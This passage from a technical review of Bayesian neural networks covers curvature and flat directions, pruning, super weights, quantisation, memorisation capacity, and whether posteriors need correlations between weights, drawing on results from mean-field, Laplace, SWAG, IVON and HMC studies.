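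They also tested how well the network's first-order expansion, which linearised Laplace also uses, predicts training. They replaced the network with its expansion at a saved checkpoint and continued training. From checkpoints 90% of the way through, the expansion predicted the fall in loss to within 10% over the whole next tenth of training. From checkpoints 10% of the way through, it failed almost immediately. The late-training result is some reassurance for linearised methods, since singular learning theory gives reasons to doubt such local approximations. But the test covers only the path that training took, and points on that path may be unlike random draws from a wide posterior.

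### Learning outside the steepest directions

Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer (2018) found in *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace* that after a short period of training, the gradient lay mostly in the space spanned by the few Hessian eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, one per class. They suggested that learning might happen in that space. If so, the remaining directions, which are nearly flat, would also be irrelevant to learning.

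Song, Ahn and Yun (2024), in *Does SGD Really Happen in Tiny Subspaces?*, showed that this conclusion was wrong for the networks they tested. They trained each network until about 95% of the gradient's length lay in the steep subspace. The training loss then stopped falling if they kept only the steep part of each update, but fell as fast as in ordinary training if they kept only the rest (the bulk part). The effect also occurred before the end of training, since their convolutional network had reached only 53% training accuracy when they began restricting the updates.

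Song and colleagues explained the result with the loss ½(1000x² + y²). Training quickly brings x close to zero, but the random choice of examples keeps moving it away, by about 0.01 per step when y = 1. At x = 0.01 and y = 1, the gradient is 10 along x and 1 along y, so more than 99% of its length is along x, the steep direction. But x contributes only 0.05 to the loss, compared with 0.5 from y. An optimiser restricted to x can therefore remove little of the loss, and the next random step puts some of it back. When they computed the gradient from the whole dataset, which removes this noise, the alignment with the steep directions disappeared.

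Later experiments mostly agree. *BSFA* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test on a transformer with 2 million weights. Tripling the bulk part of each update made training faster, while enlarging the steep part mainly made it less stable. Their practical method, which estimates the steep directions from recent updates, roughly halved the training time of language models with 72 million and 134 million weights. *Worker Disagreement Reveals Sharp Directions in Local SGD* (2026) reported the same split when several machines train copies of a network and periodically average them. In *Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions* (2025), training with bulk updates from the start often matched ordinary training but tended to diverge at higher learning rates.

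*Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian* (2024) examined how the final weights depend on the initial ones, and found that restricting training to the "bulk" prevented any progress. This appears to conflict with Song and colleagues, but the two papers define the bulk differently. Here it consists of directions in which a change to the initial weights passes through training almost unaltered, a definition that does not involve the steep directions of the loss.

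Meterez and colleagues found something similar in their language model. They used the quadratic approximation to estimate how much of the remaining loss each direction could remove, and this amount fell only slowly with rank. At the rate they measured for the GGN, the 9 million directions from the millionth to the 10-millionth would together account for about seven times as much of that loss as the 900,000 directions before them.

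The bulk contains every direction except the few steepest, including many with enough curvature to affect the loss, so it is not the same as the kernel. This is compatible with Maddox and colleagues' finding that random steps outside the steepest directions rarely change an image's predicted label. In a network with 62,000 weights, like theirs, a random step of length 1 typically moves the weights only about 0.004 along any particular direction, so it can easily miss the combination of weights that training would change next.

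### Removing weights

Pruning tests how much a network depends on particular weights by setting them to zero. In *Optimal Brain Damage* (1990), Yann LeCun and colleagues estimated the rise in loss from removing weight i as ½h_i w_i², where w_i is the weight's value and h_i is its diagonal entry in the Hessian. Alex Graves (2011) and Charles Blundell and colleagues (2015) fitted mean-field posteriors and removed the weights with the lowest signal-to-noise ratio, which is the absolute value of a weight's posterior mean divided by its posterior standard deviation.

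Both rules treat weights one at a time, which can be misleading when other weights can compensate. If training sets both weights in the two-weight example to 0.5, deleting w₁ alone raises the data loss by 12.5, but then moving w₂ to 1 restores a perfect fit to the training data. The weight w₁ can look essential or disposable, because its signal-to-noise ratio is 5 when computed from its variance given w₂ and 0.7 when computed from its marginal variance.

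Subramanian and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Ajay Jaiswal and colleagues, who found that one can remove 30–50% of a large language model's weights, smallest first and without retraining, before performance suddenly collapses. If the weights follow a Gaussian distribution, the smallest half account for only 7% of the squared length of the weight vector, so removing them moves the vector by about 27% of its length. The finding shows that the loss changes little along this particular path, but it does not mean that half of the directions are flat.

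At the other extreme, some models depend heavily on one or two weights. Mengxia Yu and colleagues traced unusually large internal signals to single weights, which they called super weights, and found that deleting these weights ruined the model. Subramanian and colleagues repeated the test, measuring perplexity and accuracy on questions with four possible answers. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

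| Model | Weights deleted | How they were chosen | Perplexity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 2 | Internal signals | 13.1 → 47,951 | 60.6% → 27.0% |
| OLMo-7B | 2 | Internal signals | 9.6 → 42,024 | 73.3% → 60.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 1 | Internal signals | 8.1 → infinite | 80.3% → 25.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2 | Largest size | 9.5 → 9.5 | 74.5% → 74.9% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2 | Largest size | 12.2 → 12.2 | 76.8% → 76.8% |

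Subramanian and colleagues tested ten models for super weights. Deleting the chosen weights was disastrous in all five models for which Yu and colleagues had supplied locations, and had no effect in the other five. In those five, Subramanian and colleagues chose weights by size alone, which they had shown to be a poor guide, so the models may have super weights elsewhere. Their conclusion that super weights are not universal therefore does not follow.

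A weight whose removal is disastrous isn't necessarily a good one to train. When Subramanian and colleagues trained only 4,096 super weights of OLMo-1B, accuracy fell to 26%, about the level of guessing. Training the same number of randomly chosen weights in the same type of layer raised accuracy to 64%, though they ran this comparison only once. Super weights are a clear case of steep directions that each nearly coincide with a single weight, but most steep directions need not line up with one weight.

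### Rounding weights

Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits. If the rounding errors are independent and have variance δ², a quadratic loss rises on average by

$$\tfrac12\,\delta^2\,\mathrm{Tr}(H)$$

so the damage depends on the sum of the eigenvalues. Real quantisation methods can do better by choosing errors that partly cancel.

Two 2024 papers, one by Tanishq Kumar and colleagues and the other by Xu Ouyang and colleagues, reported that language models become harder to quantise as they train on more data. This could be because longer training fills the weights with information and leaves fewer flat directions. In *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025) attributed most of the effect to the learning rate, which sets the size of the training steps. Developers usually reduce it towards the end of training.

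Researchers rounded saved checkpoints of models with up to 32 billion weights, trained on up to 15 trillion tokens. For SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion weights, the error from 4-bit rounding rose early in training, then barely changed for about 10 trillion tokens while the learning rate was constant. It rose sharply once the learning rate began to fall.

Their controlled experiments support the same conclusion. They trained a model with 160 million weights at a constant learning rate and reduced the rate at different points, from 12 billion to 100 billion tokens. The rounding error after each reduction was about the same. They reproduced the growth in error with more data when they used Kumar and colleagues' schedule. With their own schedule, the error grew more slowly in a 70-million-weight model and did not grow in the 160-million-weight one.

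The trace of the Hessian also stayed steady while the learning rate was constant and rose when the learning rate fell. Averaging the weights from several checkpoints instead of lowering the learning rate gave a model that was slightly worse at full precision but better after 3-bit rounding. A model's tolerance of rounding therefore depends partly on how its training ended, so it is an unreliable measure of how much the model has learned.

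### Bits stored per weight

A more direct way to measure storage is to train a network on data whose information content is known exactly. Morris and colleagues used sequences of 64 random tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each sequence contains 64 × 11 = 704 bits, and no sequence helps to predict another. They measured how many bits the trained network saved in encoding the data. The saving grew with dataset size, then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight.

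In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained networks on invented biographies with random birthdays, universities and employers. They used each network's recall accuracy to calculate the minimum number of bits it must store about these facts.

| Data and conditions | Bits per weight |
|---|---|
| Random tokens, 32-bit weights | 3.83 |
| Random tokens, 16-bit weights | 3.51 |
| Biographies, each fact seen 1,000 times | 2 |
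| Biographies, each fact seen 100 times | 1 |
| Biographies, seen 1,000 times, then rounded to 4-bit weights | 0.7 |
| Random labels, a different set of small transformers | 0.78 |

*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) obtained the last figure using Morris and colleagues' method. The difference between 0.78 and 3.5 suggests that these numbers depend on the network and the training. Each is a lower bound on what the architecture could hold, since training may not find the best way to store the data.

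Doubling the precision from 16 to 32 bits increased the capacity by only 9%, so most of the extra bits stored nothing. Allen-Zhu and Li found no loss after rounding the weights to 8 bits, but rounding to 4 bits removed about two-thirds of the stored facts. They also found that when seven-eighths of the training tokens were junk, the capacity for useful facts seen 100 times fell by a factor of 20. Marking the useful passages with a special token reduced the loss to a factor of two.

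At 3.6 bits per weight, a model with 8 billion weights could hold about 29 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. Allen-Zhu and Li estimated that even at 2 bits per weight, a 7-billion-weight model could hold more facts than English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks combined. But the 15 trillion tokens in Morris and colleagues' example take up about 7 terabytes, so the 8-billion-weight model could store only about 0.05% of them. When Morris and colleagues trained networks on real text, the networks memorised particular passages less once the dataset exceeded their capacity, and relied more on general patterns.

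These experiments measure how much a network can store, and a model trained on ordinary text may store less. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) offers indirect evidence about deployed models. Across 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion weights, the share of obscure factual questions that a model answered correctly rose steadily with the logarithm of its number of weights. Newer models did not do detectably better on these questions than older models of the same size, although their reasoning had improved. We would expect this if storing a given set of facts requires a certain number of weights and better training cannot reduce that number much. The test scores do not measure how much of the models' capacity is unused.

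### Why the measures disagree

Pruning, rounding and storage tests can give different impressions of the same network because they depend on different features of its curvature. The table compares two imaginary networks with a million weights each and a prior precision of 1. In the first, 1,000 directions have a curvature of 1,000 and the rest are exactly flat. In the second, every direction has a curvature of 1.

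| Quantity | A few steep directions | Equal curvature everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in loss from random rounding errors of size 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Effective dimensionality | 999 | 500,000 |
| Information gained from the data | 5,000 bits | 500,000 bits |

The rounding test gives the same result for both networks because their eigenvalues have the same sum, but the second has gained a hundred times as much information from its data. Deleting single weights may not distinguish them either. If the steep directions of the first network point at random relative to the weights, every weight has a curvature of about 1, as in the second, so no single weight is flat even though 99.9% of the first network's directions are.

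The storage figures limit how flat a full network can be. Storing 3.6 bits per weight would require an average direction to be about 150 times as steep as the prior, according to the bits-per-direction formula. If no direction held more than 10 bits, the data would have to determine at least 36% of the directions. The comparison is loose, because the formula describes a Gaussian posterior and the experiments measured single trained networks. Even so, a network full of random data is unlikely to be flat in nearly every direction. In a model fine-tuned on a thousand examples, by contrast, the new data determine few directions, and nearly all the information in the weights comes from pretraining.

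## Whether correlations between weights need to be modelled

In the two-weight example, no approximation with independent weights gave the right predictive variance at both inputs. But in a deep network, many weight settings compute the same function, and assuming independence may cause less error around some of them than around others. Researchers disagree about whether training finds the settings where the error is smaller.

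### Confident in two places, uncertain in between

Suppose all the training data lie near x = −1 and x = 1, so that a good posterior is much less certain at x = 0. Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019), in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, proved that a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units and independent Gaussian weights cannot be much less certain there if it is confident at both clusters. If r lies on the line between p and q, then under the conditions below the predictive variances satisfy

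$$V(r)\;\le\;V(p)+V(q)$$

With a variance of 0.01 at each cluster, the variance at x = 0 can be at most 0.02. The theorem covers every distribution with independent Gaussian weights, so a better optimiser or prior cannot raise this limit.

The inequality holds if the line passes through the origin and r is closer to the origin than p and q are. It also holds if the line crosses at a right angle a plane on which one input is zero, and r is closer to that plane than p and q are. The theorem therefore does not cover clusters at x = 1 and x = 3, although Foong and colleagues saw similar behaviour on lines between random points.

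The proof first holds the hidden-layer weights fixed. Independence then makes the output variance a sum with one term per neuron, the variance of its outgoing weight times its squared output. Every term is convex in the input x, so the sum cannot peak between the clusters. Correlated weights would add covariance terms, which can be negative and cancel the variance near the data. *'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019), an earlier workshop paper, illustrated this with two ReLU neurons fitted to two points. The function can bend at many places between the points, but moving a bend while keeping the fit requires changing several weights together.

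Predictions under the exact posterior do become much less certain between the clusters. Foong and colleagues checked this with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), a Markov-chain sampler that uses gradients to make long moves through weight space.

The limit disappears with a second hidden layer. Foong and colleagues proved that independent weights can then produce any continuous average prediction together with any continuous predictive variance. In their construction, one neuron in the second hidden layer computes the average and another computes the standard deviation. The second neuron's outgoing weight has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and nearly every other weight is practically fixed. The weights don't need to be correlated because this one random weight supplies all the uncertainty.

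The variational objective does little to favour such a posterior. With a prior variance of 1, narrowing 2,600 weights to a standard deviation of 0.01 adds about 15,000 bits to the divergence from the prior. When Foong and colleagues started from a posterior with the right uncertainty between the clusters of data, optimisation removed that uncertainty. At every depth they tried, the mean-field predictive standard deviation was often ten times too small between the clusters and somewhat too large at them.

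They also tested active learning, which repeatedly adds the label whose prediction is most uncertain. On a ship-engine dataset with 14 inputs, they started with five labels and added 50 more. The table gives the test error, where 1 is about the error of a constant prediction. Exact inference here uses the Gaussian process that the network approaches at infinite width.

| Hidden layers | Exact inference, most uncertain | Exact inference, random | Mean-field, most uncertain | Mean-field, random |
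|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.94 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.46 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.32 |

With one hidden layer, choosing data points by their mean-field uncertainty was far worse than choosing them at random, because the program ignored whole clusters near the centre of the data. With four layers, it was no longer worse than random choice but not clearly better, whereas using the exact uncertainty cut the error by a factor of three.

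### Depth in place of correlations

In *Liberty or Depth*, Farquhar, Smith and Gal (2020) argued that deep networks do not need correlated weights. They conjectured that for any network with a full covariance over its weights, some deeper network with independent weights makes similar predictions.

Farquhar and colleagues proved part of this for linear networks, where several layers multiply into a single matrix. With three or more layers of independent weights, every pair of entries in the product can be correlated, because the entries share factors. The possible covariances include the Kronecker-factored ones described below, but the proof does not establish that every covariance is possible. A ReLU-like network is linear in a small region around each input, and a similar result holds there if the activation function never outputs zero.

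Another of their theorems states that a network with two hidden layers and independent weights can match any well-behaved predictive distribution if it is wide enough. The theorem covers the output at each input separately, not how outputs at different inputs vary together. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledged that the width might have to be enormous and that variational inference might not find the right weights. Their theorems are therefore compatible with those of Foong and colleagues, and the two groups disagree about what training finds.

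To examine this, they used HMC to sample the posteriors of networks with about 1,000 weights. They then fitted two Gaussians to the samples around a single solution, one with a full covariance and one with independent weights. The two Gaussians differed greatly in shallow networks and very little in deep ones, although the sampler was less reliable for the deepest networks.

However, similar distributions over weights can give very different predictions. In the earlier model with 100 interchangeable weights, the divergence between the exact posterior and a distribution with independent weights and the same variances is only 1.8 nats (2.6 bits). Yet replacing the exact posterior with the independent distribution raises the predictive variance at the training input from 0.0099 to 0.99.

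Farquhar and colleagues also compared predictions. On the small Iris dataset, a full covariance gave better predictions when the network had one hidden layer, but not when it had more. For ImageNet, they collected published results.

| Network | Posterior | Accuracy | Log-loss | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | VOGN, independent weights | 67.4% | 1.37 | 0.029 |
| ResNet-18 | Noisy K-FAC, Kronecker-factored | 66.4% | 1.44 | 0.080 |
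| DenseNet-161 | SWAG, independent weights | 78.6% | 0.86 | 0.046 |
| DenseNet-161 | SWAG, low-rank covariance | 78.6% | 0.83 | 0.020 |
| ResNet-152 | SWAG, independent weights | 80.0% | 0.86 | 0.057 |
| ResNet-152 | SWAG, low-rank covariance | 79.1% | 0.82 | 0.028 |

They concluded that correlations matter much less in large networks. That is fair for accuracy, but modelling correlations halved the calibration error in the SWAG rows. Those rows are the better controlled comparison, because VOGN and Noisy K-FAC are different training algorithms and their results may differ for other reasons.

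In a later thesis, *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022), Farquhar trained a mean-field network with three hidden layers that was visibly less certain between two clusters of data. This single example shows that training can produce this extra uncertainty, but not that the amount is correct.

### Too much uncertainty near the data

*Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* (Odgers, Riegler and colleagues, 2026) proves that in linear regression with equal prior variances, the best mean-field posterior's predictive variance, averaged over the training inputs, is at least as large as the exact posterior's. The usual textbook warning that mean-field posteriors are overconfident is therefore only partly right.

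The errors in different directions also balance. The ratio of the mean-field variance to the exact variance, averaged over the eigenvectors of the exact covariance, is always 1. In the two-weight example, the ratios are 1.99 along (1, 1) and 0.01 along (1, −1). In a model with many flat directions, mean-field can underestimate the variance in most of them, and the ratios in the few determined directions must then be large enough to bring the average up to 1.

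This helps explain the cold posterior effect, in which networks predict better when the posterior is sharpened by raising it to the power 1/T, with a "temperature" T below 1. For a Gaussian, this multiplies the covariance by T. In the two-weight example, correcting the mean-field variance takes T = 0.50 at (1, 1) and T = 101 at (1, −1). On real regression data with 500 basis functions, Odgers and colleagues likewise found that the best temperature was below 1 for familiar inputs and higher, often above 1, for unfamiliar ones.

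### Comparisons with long sampling runs

Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) ran HMC on a 20-layer ResNet in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, using 512 specialised processors and as much computation as 60 million epochs of ordinary training. They measured how closely methods that need less computation matched HMC's predictions on CIFAR-10. Agreement is the share of images for which a method and HMC choose the same class. Total variation is half the summed absolute difference between their class probabilities, so lower values mean a closer match. The HMC row compares one chain with the other two.

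| Method | Agreement, clean images | Total variation, clean images | Agreement, corrupted images | Accuracy, corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 94.0% | 0.074 | 86.0% | 70.9% |
| Best cheap sampler | 92.7% | 0.099 | 80.9% | 76.4% |
| Ensemble of 50 networks | 91.5% | 0.115 | 79.3% | 77.0% |
| Mean-field | 88.8% | 0.136 | 75.5% | 75.4% |
| Single network | 85.5% | 0.190 | 72.0% | 71.0% |

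Mean-field came closer to HMC than a single network did, but not as close as the ensemble. The assumption that weights are independent may not be the main reason it fell short of the ensemble. The mean-field posterior covered only one solution, while the ensemble covered 50. *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* (2025) notes that many approximations cover only one. A Gaussian with correlations around one solution would have separated the effect of assuming independence from the effect of covering only one solution, but Izmailov and colleagues did not include one, or any Laplace approximation. In Kobialka and colleagues' comparison, Laplace had a worse log predictive density than even mean-field.

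A NeurIPS 2021 competition scored methods by how closely they matched an HMC reference. The winner combined several separately trained Gaussians, each with independent weights. This suggests that a method can match such a reference well without modelling correlations between weights around each solution.

HMC is an imperfect reference because its chains agreed well on predictions but had not fully explored the weights. Matching it also isn't always an advantage. On corrupted images, HMC was less accurate than any other method in the table, so a high score on those images is poor evidence of an accurate posterior.

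### Between a diagonal and a full covariance

Several structures record some of the correlations. The table shows their sizes for a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 neurons, at four bytes per number.

| Covariance | Memory |
|---|---|
| Independent weights | 4 megabytes |
| Kronecker-factored | 8 megabytes |
| Diagonal plus 20 directions | 84 megabytes |
| Separate full block for each neuron | 4 gigabytes |
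| Full | 4 terabytes |

A Kronecker-factored covariance combines a matrix U for the layer's inputs with a matrix V for its neurons. If W_ij connects input i to neuron j, then

$$\mathrm{Cov}(W_{ij},W_{i'j'})=U_{ii'}V_{jj'}$$

All the neurons must therefore share one pattern of correlations among their incoming weights, up to scale. In 2018 Hippolyt Ritter and colleagues used this structure for the Laplace approximation. *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) lists this approach among the ways to make the Hessian computationally feasible.

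A diagonal-plus-low-rank covariance, as in SWAG, gives every weight its own variance and adds extra variance along a few directions. It suits a posterior with a few wide directions, but the model with 100 interchangeable weights has 99 wide directions. A covariance with 20 extra directions can make the prediction at the training input certain only by making nearly all the other directions narrow. Using the low-rank part to describe curvature rather than variance gives the exact posterior, because it only requires adding one steep direction to the prior's precision matrix.

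### Confining the posterior to low-rank matrices

Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks*, presented at the ICML conference, put the distribution on factors of the weights instead. They write each m × n weight matrix as

$$W=AB^{\top}$$

where A is m × r, B is n × r, and the rank r is small. The entries of A and B are independent Gaussians, but the entries of W are not independent, because they share factors. The method learns a mean and a variance for r(m + n) numbers instead of mn.

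For example, let r = 1 and give every entry of A and B a mean of 1 and a variance of 0.1. Two weights in the same row or column of W then have a correlation of 0.48, while weights that share neither are uncorrelated. W is the two-layer case of the products that Farquhar and colleagues studied, which needed three layers for every pair of weights to be correlated.

The posterior gives zero probability to matrices of rank above r. "Singular" here means that the posterior is confined to a set of zero volume, and does not refer to singular learning theory. For a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix and r = 15, the allowed set has 29,775 dimensions out of a million. The method therefore removes most directions whether or not the data have determined them.

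Toure and Stephens bounded the loss in fit. Let W* be the best unrestricted matrix, with singular values σᵢ, and W*ᵣ its best approximation of rank r. For inputs no longer than R and a loss ℓ that changes by at most L per unit change in the output,

$$\big|\mathbb{E}[\ell(W^*x,y)]-\mathbb{E}[\ell(W_r^*x,y)]\big|\;\le\;LR\sqrt{\sum_{i>r}\sigma_i^2}$$

If training finds another matrix W instead of W*ᵣ, the distance between the two adds to the sum under LR. The bound is small when the singular values fall quickly, as they did in the word-embedding layer of a transformer. But the bound compares two fixed matrices and does not guarantee that the low-rank posterior keeps the right predictive variance.

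They tested the method, with ranks between 14 and 20, on predicting deaths in intensive care, air pollution in Beijing and the sentiment of film reviews. The unfamiliar data came from newborn patients, another city and news articles, respectively. As before, a detection score of 0.5 means chance performance.

| Measure | Low-rank | Mean-field, full matrices | Ensemble of five | SWAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
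| Intensive care, log-loss | 0.433 | 0.401 | 0.300 | 0.359 |
| Intensive care, detection | 0.802 | 0.770 | 0.738 | 0.634 |
| Air pollution, average error | 10.63 | 10.55 | 10.45 | 10.54 |
| Air pollution, detection | 0.710 | 0.492 | 0.730 | 0.585 |
| Reviews, accuracy | 80.6% | 75.2% | 82.5% | 80.8% |
| Reviews, detection | 0.640 | 0.622 | 0.657 | 0.613 |

The low-rank method detected unfamiliar data better than mean-field on all three tasks, though only the air-pollution gap is clearly larger than the variation between runs. The ensemble predicted better on all three tasks, but on the review task it had 49.6 million trainable parameters, compared with 1.5 million for the low-rank method and 19.8 million for mean-field.

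Toure and Stephens credited the correlations with improving the prediction intervals' coverage of the Beijing data, but coverage was 79.0% with the low-rank method and 78.8% with independent weights, so the correlations can't have mattered much there. The detection results are also hard to attribute to the correlations, because the low-rank method changes the average weights and the number of trainable values as well as the covariance.

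### Independent weights at scale

The best evidence that independence can suffice in practice comes from IVON (Improved Variational Online Newton), a mean-field method that takes about as much computation as the standard optimiser Adam. At each step it draws weights from the current posterior and computes the gradient. It estimates each weight's curvature by multiplying the gradient by the weight's random displacement and dividing by its variance. The variance is then

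$$\sigma^2=\frac{1}{N(h+\delta)}$$

where h is a running average of the curvature, N the number of training examples and δ the weight decay. This is the variance of a weight given all the others, like the 1/101 in the two-weight example.

Shen, Daheim and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks*, trained language models of up to 773 million weights with IVON. The largest reached a perplexity of 12.6, against 13.0 with AdamW, a common version of Adam. On ImageNet, IVON reached 77.5% accuracy and ordinary stochastic gradient descent (SGD) 76.6%. Most of that gain came from better average weights, since a single network at the posterior mean reached 77.3%. Averaging over the posterior mainly improved calibration, reducing the error from 0.035 to 0.022.

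The results for a small ResNet on CIFAR-10 allow a comparison between posteriors.

| Method | Covariance | Log-loss | Detection of house numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes by Backprop | Independent weights | 0.289 | 0.870 |
| IVON | Independent weights | 0.219 | 0.892 |
| SWAG | Diagonal plus 20 directions | 0.230 | 0.889 |
| Last-layer Laplace, linearised | Last layer only | 0.284 | 0.869 |
| Ensemble of five | None | 0.198 | – |
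| Five IVON posteriors | Independent within each | 0.179 | – |

Bayes by Backprop and IVON use the same family of distributions, but their results differ much more than those of IVON and SWAG. On these tests, the training algorithm mattered more than the correlations. However, SWAG did clearly better on the most heavily corrupted images.

Researchers still use IVON, for example to study delayed generalisation in *A Bayesian Perspective on the Role of Epistemic Uncertainty for Delayed Generalization* (2026). But its advantage has not appeared in every study. Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin (2026), in *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks*, found that IVON and Bayes by Backprop performed worst of seven methods on three image datasets, even at their best temperatures. The best methods trained several networks together and pushed them to differ from each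 other. Tuning may explain part of the disagreement. Cheng and colleagues searched only over learning rates, their schedules and batch sizes, while Shen and colleagues found that the initial curvature estimate also matters. Shen and colleagues also warned that IVON works poorly with batch normalisation, a standard part of the ResNet-18 that Cheng and colleagues used.

### Separating the explanations for success

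When a method that treats weights as independent does well, degeneracy is one possible reason. Hinton and van Camp suggested in 1993 that training would find a version of the network for which assuming independence does the least harm. The deep networks that Farquhar and colleagues sampled are consistent with this idea. But the freedom to choose between versions also allows overpruning, where the version that scores best on the training objective has unused neurons.

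Adjusting the prior or the temperature can also hide missing correlations. Cheng and colleagues found that switching between four families of prior changed little, while changing the temperature had a large effect on the mean-field results. They kept each prior's settings fixed, so they did not test tuning its scale. Izmailov and colleagues found that HMC did not need low temperatures when they left out data augmentation (training on altered copies of images). Cheng and colleagues also left it out, but mean-field still needed low temperatures. This suggests that the approximation is a cause, as Odgers and colleagues' theory predicts.

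The good performance of Laplace methods may come from linearised prediction rather than from modelling correlations between weights. *Adapting the Linearised Laplace Model Evidence for Modern Deep Learning* (2022) describes linearised Laplace as one of the few Bayesian methods that compete with ensembles. The version that Cheng and colleagues tested treated all weights as independent and still achieved a good log-likelihood, though with poor calibration, so correlations cannot explain the good log-likelihood. A fair test of whether correlations matter would compare a diagonal covariance with a full one, using linearised predictions for both.

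Finally, a benchmark may not test correlations, because most benchmarks score one prediction at a time. In the two-weight example, independent weights with the correct variances of 0.50 give the correct predictive variance at (1, 0) and at (0, 1). But under the exact posterior, the two outputs have a correlation of −0.99, so learning one nearly determines the other. A program using the independent posterior would request both labels, and scoring the two predictions separately would not reveal the mistake.

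## Which weights or directions to treat as random

A full covariance over all the weights of a large network is too big to store, so anyone who wants to keep the correlations between weights has to make only part of the network random. Daxberger and colleagues chose individual weights with large variances. Others have chosen a whole layer, a few directions that training followed, or a small set of added weights. One of the main arguments for using few random weights does not involve flat directions.

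### What a few random biases can do

*Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?* (Sharma, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) proves that a network with only a few random biases can approximate any continuous conditional distribution, meaning the distribution of the output y at each input x. The proof combines two older results. By the noise outsourcing lemma, one can always write y as a function g(η, x), where η is Gaussian noise that does not depend on x. For example, if y is Gaussian with mean m(x) and standard deviation s(x), then g(η, x) = m(x) + s(x)η. By the universal approximation theorem, a wide enough network can approximate any continuous function, including g if g is continuous. A network that receives both x and η can therefore approximate the distribution of y, and random biases can supply η.

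The networks in the theorem have at least as many random biases as outputs, and enough ordinary units to carry x intact to the later layers. The randomness also has to enter before the last layer, so that later layers can reshape the noise into a skewed or two-peaked distribution. If only the last layer's weights are random and they are Gaussian, the output at every input is Gaussian too. Classification doesn't need random weights, because a network without them can already output the right class probabilities. The theorem does not cover the usual Bayesian neural network, in which every weight is random, because a fully random layer can blur x so much that later layers cannot recover it.

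This argument rests on expressive power, so it would hold equally well for a network with no flat directions. The data need not narrow the distribution of the biases, so η can stand for output noise that remains however many observations there are. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect the right uncertainty where data are missing. It also treats each input separately. If one random bias supplies all the uncertainty, the outputs at all inputs depend on a single number, and observing one output can determine all the others. Freezing w₂ in the two-weight example had the same effect.

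### Experiments with partly random networks

The experiments give more evidence about predictions where data is missing. Sharma and colleagues fitted a small network to about 50 points along a line, then ran HMC over the weights of the first hidden layer alone and over all the weights. The error bars in the gap between the points were similar, and sampling only the first layer took about a seventh of the time. On tabular data, they made the weights with the largest absolute values random. Making more weights random improved the predictions at first, then stopped helping. On gap splits, which test predictions away from the training data, making still more weights random worsened the predictions, even with HMC.

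For image classifiers on CIFAR-10, they tried several approximations. With a Kronecker-factored Laplace approximation, making only the input and output layers random gave slightly better log-likelihoods than making every layer random, with 900 times fewer random weights. This choice also beat a subset chosen by SWAG variance, even though that subset had more random weights and a full covariance. With SWAG, making the input layer and the first block of layers random worked best. The table gives the log-loss for mean-field posteriors on a larger network.

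| Random weights | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.187 | 0.862 |
| All | 0.214 | 0.944 |
| Input layer | 0.187 | 0.861 |
| Output layer | 0.189 | 0.933 |
| Output layer and last block | 0.168 | 0.834 |

Making all the weights random gave the worst results, and making only the input layer random was no better than using an ordinary network with no random weights. The only choice that clearly improved on the ordinary network was making the output layer and the last block random. Coker and colleagues showed that mean-field approximations can deteriorate as the number of random weights grows, so these results do not show that an exact posterior over all the weights would predict badly.

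Sharma and colleagues also doubted that anyone has an accurate full posterior to compare with. They re-examined the three HMC chains from the run on 512 processors. All three predicted the same class for 90% of clean CIFAR-10 images, but for fewer than 60% of images under some corruptions. Resampling a single chain gave over 94% agreement, so the small number of samples alone did not explain the disagreement. The best set of random layers differed between inference methods, so anyone using a new method has to find the best set by trial.

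### Random last layers

The most popular choice is to make only the last layer random. The earlier layers turn an input x into a list of features φ(x), and the last layer is a linear model of those features. The posterior over the last layer's weights is small, and the predictive variance is φ(x)ᵀΣφ(x), where Σ is the covariance of those weights.

Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, proved a guarantee for inputs far from the data. If one multiplies an input by a growing number δ, a ReLU network eventually becomes linear in δ, so its class score grows without limit and its confidence approaches 100%. With random last-layer weights, the standard deviation of the score grows in proportion to δ as well. For two classes, the limiting confidence is then at most

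$$\operatorname{logistic}\!\left(\frac{\lVert\mu\rVert}{\sqrt{(\pi/8)\,\lambda_{\min}}}\right)$$

where μ is the mean of the last layer's weights, λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue of Σ, and logistic(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ). With a single weight of mean 1 and variance 0.25, the limit is 96%. With a variance of 0.0025, it is within about 10⁻¹⁴ of certainty. The bound depends on the best-determined direction, so it becomes weaker as data accumulate.

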